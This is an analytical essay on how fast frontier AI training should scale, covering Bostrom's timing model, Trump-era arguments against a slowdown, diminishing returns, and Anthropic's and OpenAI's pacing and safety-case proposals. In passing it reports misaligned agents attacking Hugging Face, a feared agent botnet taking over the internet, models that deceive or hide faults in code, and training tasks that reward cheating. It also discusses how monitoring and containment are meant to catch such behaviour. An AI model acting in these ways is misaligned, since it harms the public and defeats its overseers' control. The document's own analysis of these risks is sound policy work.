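Some critics doubt that readers will respect that limit. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicts that people will quote the calculation as vague support for acceleration. Someone replies in the paper's defense that it studies a single element of a larger ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

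Leaving out future generations probably makes the largest difference. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts them. If humanity's future could last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of it, and cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would justify the wait.

### Trump, Sacks and the lead over China

The US administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI development after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that the government already has enough power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that emergency regulation would lose the race to China.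 Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump also thinks winning would help with the dangers, presumably because the leading country would have the best defences and the most say over the rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

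This argument is hard to combine with the one about the victims of delay. If China would build the same systems at about the same time, the United States would lose its lead by pausing, but the pause would hardly delay a cure for cancer. It would delay the cure substantially only if other countries were not close behind. If a rival were a year or so behind, both arguments would partly hold, so their combined strength depends on the size of the lead and on how rivals respond when one developer stops.

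David Sacks objects more specifically to a proposed industry body that would test and approve models before release. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, and he was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site. The article quotes him in August calling the body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would wait in line for tests and that aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve a product, so China would win. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Anthropic, his main target, points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported.

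By November, Sacks was also warning that officials could use an approval system to demand censorship of opinions they disliked, an objection that would apply even if approval took only a day.

Sacks does not object to a company slowing down on its own. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. His alternative to approval is product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026. Developers waiting for approval to release a model could also keep training larger ones, so the DMV comparison is a stronger argument against slow approval than against limits on training.

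The administration has not kept to its own case against official control. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company shut off access for everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship. Sacks defended the government's position the next day. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration was by then in effect running an approval system, with no published standard for passing it. A supporter could reply that blocking a particular model is different from making every model wait, but they would still be conceding that some models are too dangerous to leave to the market alone.

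### Zuckerberg's case for leaving it to each company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because each developer already has reasons to be careful. He argued in September 2026 that people won't use agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. His example is Meta's Muse model, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security. He wrote that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

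Zuckerberg is not arguing for unlimited scaling either. He wants companies to use independent evaluators and to put most of their computing power into products for people rather than a race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, goes further. He considers safety an engineering matter that gives little reason for new regulation or a slowdown (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that larger training runs need, so Huang has a direct financial interest in continued scaling.

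The Muse delay shows that a company can stop on its own when it sees a reason to. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop if waiting meant losing a large market, or if it had misjudged the danger.

### Private gains and shared risks

A developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, while the harm from a serious accident would fall mostly on other people. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies racing to satisfy investors also decide whether their own systems are safe. When deciding how long to delay, such a company would count all of its own lost revenue but only part of the public's risk, so it would not wait long enough.

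Sacks and Zuckerberg would answer that liability makes the company pay for the public's losses. That seems right for ordinary harms. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Amodei has warned of attacks by AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more. The catastrophe in Bostrom's model would leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit. Customer demand doesn't prevent every harm either, because a customer may want a model to help break into a hospital's computers.

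The executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but wanting to survive may not make them careful enough. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and people who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### How large and how soon

"As far as resources allow" also doesn't set a definite limit, because someone has to decide which resources a run may use. A larger run for GPT-5, for example, would have taken chips from OpenAI's users and researchers. Every developer stops at some budget and must judge how else it could use the money and chips. Supporters can accept this and say that the developer should set the budget, without a regulator lowering it. Whether the next increase is worthwhile then depends on the evidence about returns.

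The size of the benefits doesn't settle how fast to go, either. During a pause in training, doctors and researchers could keep using the models they already have, so they would lose only what the next model would have added. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. A supporter would reply that a year's pause now still delays the eventual benefits by a year, and that waiting helps only if safety improves in the meantime. Bostrom's rates of safety progress are assumptions, and his results depend heavily on them. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, his model gives an immediate launch if safety work removes 1 per cent of the risk each year, and a wait of more than nine years if it removes 10 per cent.

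## The case for stopping when returns no longer justify the cost

The commercial view is that a developer should stop scaling when the next increase in compute would be worth less than it costs. People can hold this view without believing that AI is dangerous. A developer may hold it to protect its profits, and a critic may hold it because they think the same money, chips and electricity would do more good elsewhere. The critic will usually want to stop sooner, since the developer's profits don't reflect all the pollution or the research that larger runs crowd out.

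Before ChatGPT was released, *Green AI* (2019) noted that spending more on models still improved results, though "at an increasingly lower rate", and called for research into where the gains might run out.

### Two meanings of diminishing returns

Scaling laws already include diminishing returns. With the corrected constants in the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that further scaling could still remove, provided the developer splits the compute well between parameters and data. At 1e24 FLOP, that removable loss is about 0.142. The next three tenfold increases would have these effects:

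| Increase in compute (FLOP) | Extra compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 to 1e25 | 9e24 | 0.048 |
| 1e25 to 1e26 | 9e25 | 0.032 |
| 1e26 to 1e27 | 9e26 | 0.021 |

The third increase needs 100 times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by less than half as much. Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that people who announce diminishing returns must be making a stronger claim than this, that models have begun to do worse than the known power laws predict.

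Even if scaling laws correctly predict a model's loss, its developer can still lose money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they predict technical measures, which may not match what users will pay for. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although it had improved about as much as the laws predicted.

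### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker plotted two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models and found smaller models outperforming larger ones throughout. She attributes this to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

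The small models took more compute to train than one would expect from their parameter counts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2e23 FLOP, enough to train a 77-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio. Distillation also requires someone to have trained the larger model first.

Hooker has gone further in interviews. "Scaling laws are broken now," she told The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), although she does not think reinforcement learning is a dead end. Her leaderboard evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It compares new small models with old large ones, which can show that methods improved but not that a larger model trained with the new methods would do no better.

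Hooker also has money at stake. Her start-up, Adaption Labs, is betting on efficient models that keep learning from use, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). She predicted in that article that no leading developer would quadruple the size of its model in the next year, and told Fortune (2026) that the current architecture is close to saturated. Outsiders can't check the prediction because developers keep those sizes secret.

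### When a small model is enough

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, accept that scale is useful in some cases but think the field values it far too highly. They collected test results for several kinds of task and found that scores often level off at modest model sizes. A model using 1 gigabyte of memory does well at outlining organs in medical scans, and 0.7 gigabytes is enough for detecting objects in photographs. On the tables of data that most businesses keep, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and train much faster.

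The most persuasive examples for stopping come from medicine. Researchers predicting whether epilepsy patients would have further seizures got equally good results from deep learning and from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Medical data is often scarce, and a large model can easily memorise a small set of patients. Booking.com found that beyond a certain point, better predictions stopped bringing in more business.

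All these tasks have a clear definition and a score, so they are poor evidence about writing software or proving theorems, which frontier developers want to sell. They do suggest that many customers are paying for larger models than they need. In Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* (2026), Hooker estimates that 90 per cent of requests are simple and wants models to spend less compute on them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws on Varoquaux's work to recommend comparing every large model with a simpler one and reporting the compute, energy and memory needed for both training and use.

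Small general models are particularly weak at rare skills. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and mixed in two artificial tasks at different frequencies. Only the larger models reliably learned the rarest versions of the tasks. In small models, training on common material kept overwriting what they had learned from one rare example before the next appeared.

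The researchers suggest adding more examples of the wanted skill to the training data instead of enlarging the model. This works for a developer that knows which skill it wants. But a developer selling a general assistant doesn't know which rare skills its users will need, so the experiment gives it a reason to build a larger model.

### Why test scores have to flatten

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Hemant Shukla estimates that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. He fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 1e24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 1e25, using an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's loss formula. The curve passes 90 per cent at 1e25 FLOP and levels off near 95.

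The estimate of 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase in compute is weak for several reasons. An S-shaped curve levels off whatever the data, and so do the alternatives Shukla tried. His figures range from 12 points per tenfold increase at 1e25 FLOP to 3 points at 1e26 and under 1 point beyond 1e27, so the estimate describes only part of the range. Anthropic hasn't published Claude 4.1's training compute. The rule of thumb gives 6.3e24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, about six times Shukla's figure, which would put his two models less than a factor of two apart in compute and make the curve between them much steeper. The models also differ in training methods, so the curve can't isolate the effect of compute.

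Shukla is still right that the curve must flatten, because no model can score more than 100 per cent. A model at 90 per cent can gain only ten more points, however much those points are worth. Going from 90 to 95 per cent adds five points and halves the errors. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 12 per cent of the time. That rises to 36 per cent if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent.

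The last points on a test can also be worthless, for example when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out how two measures of the same models can give opposite impressions. One is the error rate on a single step. The other is the time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that succeeds half the time has about

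n ≈ 0.69/ε

steps. An error rate of 1 per cent gives 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives 690. Accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point, while the horizon has grown tenfold.

They then compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a constant budget that gains only from better chips and methods. On any measure with a maximum, the second developer eventually catches up. On a measure without one, the gap lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Chess programs illustrate both outcomes. A cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so a larger computer has no advantage against humans, but it may still beat the phone.

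A developer deciding whether to scale therefore needs to know what its customers pay for. If they want a routine task done correctly, cheaper rivals will soon be able to do it too, and a huge training run gives the developer only a short lead. If they will always pay more for longer tasks or fewer errors, the lead can last. However, assuming that errors on successive tokens are independent, Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the original Chinchilla results that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 49 times as much.

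### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into a single scale with no fixed maximum, so scores can keep rising after models master any one test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists it at 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before.

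That record rules out a general halt in progress but is consistent with diminishing returns, because the index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If spending grows exponentially while the index gains a steady number of points each year, each point costs more than the one before. A point also has no fixed monetary value.

METR's time horizons have grown even faster. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which leaves the increase at nearly fiftyfold. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Beyond that length,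 a slowdown would be hard to distinguish from an acceleration.

Scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems, known as Tier 4, will now barely rise, however much better the next models are. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. The original set had 50 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors in the test can't account for most of a rise that large.

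### Compute or better methods

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would have risen only about fivefold between those two FrontierMath scores. Better methods, including RL and longer reasoning, must have contributed a lot, though some of them also use substantial compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the effect of compute from that of training methods by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers kept the methods almost constant. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute along a fairly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but the line flattened for the largest models. This seems to be partly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Adjusting for this improved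 the fit. The researchers had only two families and estimated the Qwen horizons from other tests, but their comparison is better evidence on the effect of compute than one between models from different years.

They also estimate that better methods have been worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. Compute itself has grown fourfold a year, so it accounts for a little over half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A developer that stopped adding chips couldn't count on keeping the growth that comes from better methods, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and Fogelson and colleagues cite work finding that many improvements help large runs more than small ones.

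Letting models think for longer probably doesn't avoid diminishing returns either. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that a developer can double training compute, halve inference compute and get the same performance. Under that assumption, exponential growth in inference compute brings the same shrinking gains, though the paper allows that reasoning might be fundamentally different.

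### What larger runs cost

According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on trends in AI hardware, a system of 100,000 H100 chips costs about $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and other equipment. If the system lasts four years, a three-month training run uses up about $280 million of its value, before electricity and salaries.

Suppose a developer is considering spending $5 billion on a training run instead of $500 million. It expects to sell the model for a year and keep half the revenue after paying to serve users, which is close to the gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent that Varoquaux and colleagues cite for generative AI. To recover the extra $4.5 billion, the developer must earn $9 billion more in revenue from the larger model than it would have from the smaller one. Another tenfold increase in training spending would require a further $90 billion in revenue.

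OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $6 billion, according to Sherwood News, and a company of that size could not have added $9 billion in sales. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. At that size, $9 billion would be an increase of only 13 per cent. Companies can therefore justify spending more on training as the market grows, and a run that would be reckless one year can be sensible two years later. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* calls the business case the most important factor in whether scaling continues.

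The industry as a whole is spending far more than the leading developers earn. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent on 2025. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning perhaps $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending.

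The comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because the four also build data centres for search, advertising and other cloud customers, and the equipment lasts for years. Spread over five years, $725 billion is $145 billion a year. But another year of spending at that rate would add $145 billion to the annual cost, so investors need revenue to keep growing quickly. Fogelson and colleagues judge that revenue has so far grown fast enough to support larger training runs. They also point out that a company whose revenue stopped rising with scale would have to stop increasing its compute.

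### Electricity and other uses

The online essay *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* describes 5-gigawatt training systems by around 2030. Running at full power, one would use 44 terawatt-hours a year. Varoquaux and colleagues cite estimates that data centres recently used 1 to 1.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and a 2024 forecast that their consumption would double within two years and exceed Japan's.

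*On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) objects that data centres take renewable energy away from other uses. Whether they do depends on how quickly the local grid can add supply. A company that pays for a new power station takes less from its neighbours than one that buys the output of an existing wind farm, though the new station still uses equipment and workers that others might have wanted.

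Stopping larger training runs would save less electricity than it seems to. Varoquaux and colleagues calculate that within a few weeks, people's use of a model like ChatGPT consumes more energy than training it did, and a developer with idle training chips can use them to serve more customers. Using smaller models would save more, since a general-purpose model uses more energy per query than one built for the task. Even then, cheaper answers may lead people to ask so many more questions that total energy use rises.

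One recent experiment offers only weak evidence that longer training wastes energy. Dwyer (2026), in *Revisiting Training Scale*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens, 50 times each, and found that efficiency fell sharply as the number of tokens rose. But the efficiency score divides by the number of tokens, so doubling them lowers the score unless the model improves enough to compensate. The runs were also millions of times shorter than a frontier run, so they provide almost no evidence about where a large developer should stop.

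### If compute grows more slowly

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute used to train the largest systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, while compute per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold. Rising budgets account for the rest of the growth. If budgets stopped rising, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly seven years, up from less than two today. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that fairly fast growth will last until 2029 to 2031, when training compute would cost each leading company at least $50 billion a year.

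Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of such a slowdown on AI systems using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research and training compute. Models would then reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the old trend implied.

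They assumed that horizons double every seven months, which now looks too slow. More recent estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, are close to four months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured in the spring. At four months per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. That extrapolation starts at the limit of what METR can measure, so it could easily be wrong by a year. If it is roughly right, slower compute growth would come too late to delay the one-month horizon, but would still delay longer and more reliable work.

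The forecast also assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. It therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do so much of the research that methods improve ever faster without more chips. A developer that expected such a singularity would have a reason to stop scaling up its training runs, though it might want the same chips for experiments.

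### Predictions of a wall

Several confident predictions about the limits of scaling have failed. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many people dismissed GPT-3 in 2020 as a colossal waste for moderate gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later warned that the world might not have enough compute to keep scaling, but training runs kept growing for years. CSET's *Scaling AI* describes a projection in which a billion-dollar model would pass about 80 per cent of a test and a trillion-dollar model only 90 per cent. Users had already beaten both scores by finding better ways to apply existing models.

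More recently, Dubach repeated Marcus's view that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was marginal. The sixtyfold increase in time horizon makes that view hard to defend for software work, even if people asking a chatbot everyday questions noticed little difference.

Hooker's claim about a saturated architecture is still unresolved, though the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 counts against it. According to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AI as capable as people. Nobody has tested that, because developers also improve the data, methods and tools with each new model. No developer has yet had to earn back the cost of a $50 billion training run.

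## The case for scaling only as fast as safeguards allow

Supporters of pacing usually express their view as a conditional rule. A developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would need before training a model with that ability any further. If tests show that a model has the ability, training continues only if those safeguards exist.

Under this rule, the size of the next training run depends on progress in computer security and in alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developer intends. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still accept the rule, because someone who expects no danger for decades also expects the rule to block no runs for decades. The rule also avoids the need to guess, as Bostrom did, how fast safety work will go, because any pause lasts until the work is done.

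### What the companies promised

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve developers had a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such conditions.

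A promise to halt development is the part of a safety policy that limits training. Many safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, only protect a model that the public can use. They don't help if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) or if the model causes harm from the developer's own computers before release.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Under the policy, a model that reaches either threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

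In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever it could train stronger models before it could meet its own safety standards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

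A missing safeguard is no longer enough to stop a run, because Anthropic must also be well ahead of other developers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead to meet this condition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area it sets two levels:

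| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Opens a new kind of route to severe harm |
| Biological example | Helps a novice with basic training to make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Safeguards against harm | Before deployment | During development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

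Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can finish training a model at the High level and keep it in-house if its security is good enough. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards against the harm itself during development. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed separating deployment from further training in this way.

### Safety cases

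With thresholds alone, a run continues as long as no test has found a dangerous ability, so a developer with poor tests can continue longer than one with good tests. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is safe enough to proceed. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a run stops if the argument is missing or weak.

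A safety case for an RL run would have to address how a model might cause harm while it practises tasks. The developer might argue that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitoring software would catch an attempt, and that engineers could shut the run down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as results from a team that tried to break out of the test environment. The developer would also have to show that the tasks don't reward cheating. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. He attributed them partly to Anthropic's imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

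### Amodei's reasons for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

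He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access like employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae objects that this step lets others check what Anthropic does without slowing the company down, and that every step that would slow it depends on someone else.

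### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided outside evidence on Amodei's first reason. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

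METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

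Faster AI progress is good evidence for pacing because it leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build. If models improve twice as fast as before, they will make what used to be a year's progress in that time. AI can speed up safety research too, but probably not all of it equally. A model can write monitoring code in an afternoon, but people still need time to watch how a new system behaves.

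The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new technique can speed up progress without AI doing more of the research, and METR grants that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported in interviews and informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling, unless they overestimate the gain or something other than their own work now limits the pace.

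Even so, the finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a regulator watching only released products would notice it late.

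METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their view of the bottlenecks several times as they received more data, so this part of the forecast is weak.

### Amodei's proposed law

In his second essay, Amodei asks for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article from Freedom Bunker, developers would have to assess the risks before each frontier training run, and government agencies or testers they license could block a release. Pacing is the legal block on training past certain levels of capability, which Amodei prefers to a cap on compute. The law could also block deployment, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Pacing would add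 a legal penalty to the companies' conditional rule.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability by complying with federal rules. David Sacks offers liability as an alternative to approval. Amodei answers, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the essay, that liability alone can't make AI safe.

The speed limit is the most unusual proposal. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls experimental, for each new model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff can use the model for safety work but not for research on making later models more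 capable.

A simple model shows when such a wait would matter. Suppose capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use, and that the rule keeps this model T years behind the newest one. If k is the continuous yearly growth rate without a wait, the growth rate with a wait, g, is given by

g = k × e<sup>−gT</sup>

The table shows how long capability would take to double with Anthropic's wait and with a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range.

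| Doubling time with no wait | With 14 days | With 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.6 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |

The 75-day wait makes little difference to slow self-improvement but more than halves the speed of very fast self-improvement, so the comparison with a control rod is fair. The wait would not stop growth, and 14 days would do little unless models were doubling in capability every month or two. The real effect would probably be smaller than in the table, because human researchers and new chips also contribute to progress, and a developer could run many more copies of an older model during the wait.

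The formula leaves out a second purpose of the wait, which is to give people two or three months to study a model before its work becomes part of its successor. If a model had learned to hide faults in the code it writes, those months might be the last good opportunity to find out.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

The second of the two principles in Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November is the familiar one that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. It proposes to measure progress towards the thresholds mainly with perplexity, alongside other tests.

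Altman and Brockman's first principle goes further, calling for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman says he expects monitorability and alignment to be what holds back near-term progress, and calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

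Amodei's conditional rule has no such limit. A developer that had solved alignment and security could meet all his thresholds and keep scaling, but under the OpenAI proposal it might still have to stop because people had fallen too far behind.

### Who would decide

Amodei would give the decision to public bodies, with Congress writing the law and agencies or their licensed testers applying it. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Like Sacks, he also expects the rules to favour large companies. His first objection applies to any regulator with real power, and courts and legislatures are the usual remedy. Leaving the decision to developers wouldn't avoid this problem, since they would have the same power and more money at stake.

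Altman and Brockman are vaguer. They want developers to agree on common standards and concede that interpreting these will require some judgement, but they don't say whose. They write that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed people, but they propose no procedure for answering it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability and an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits.

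The difference matters most when a threshold is open to dispute. Under Amodei's law, an agency could block a model that its developer considered safe. Under a shared industry standard with no named judge, the developer would presumably have the last word, at least at first.

### Developers as their own judges

For now, developers decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the risk assessments for more powerful runs, and the company will decide in January whether its postponed run can start. Both the officer and the company have a lot to lose from a long delay.

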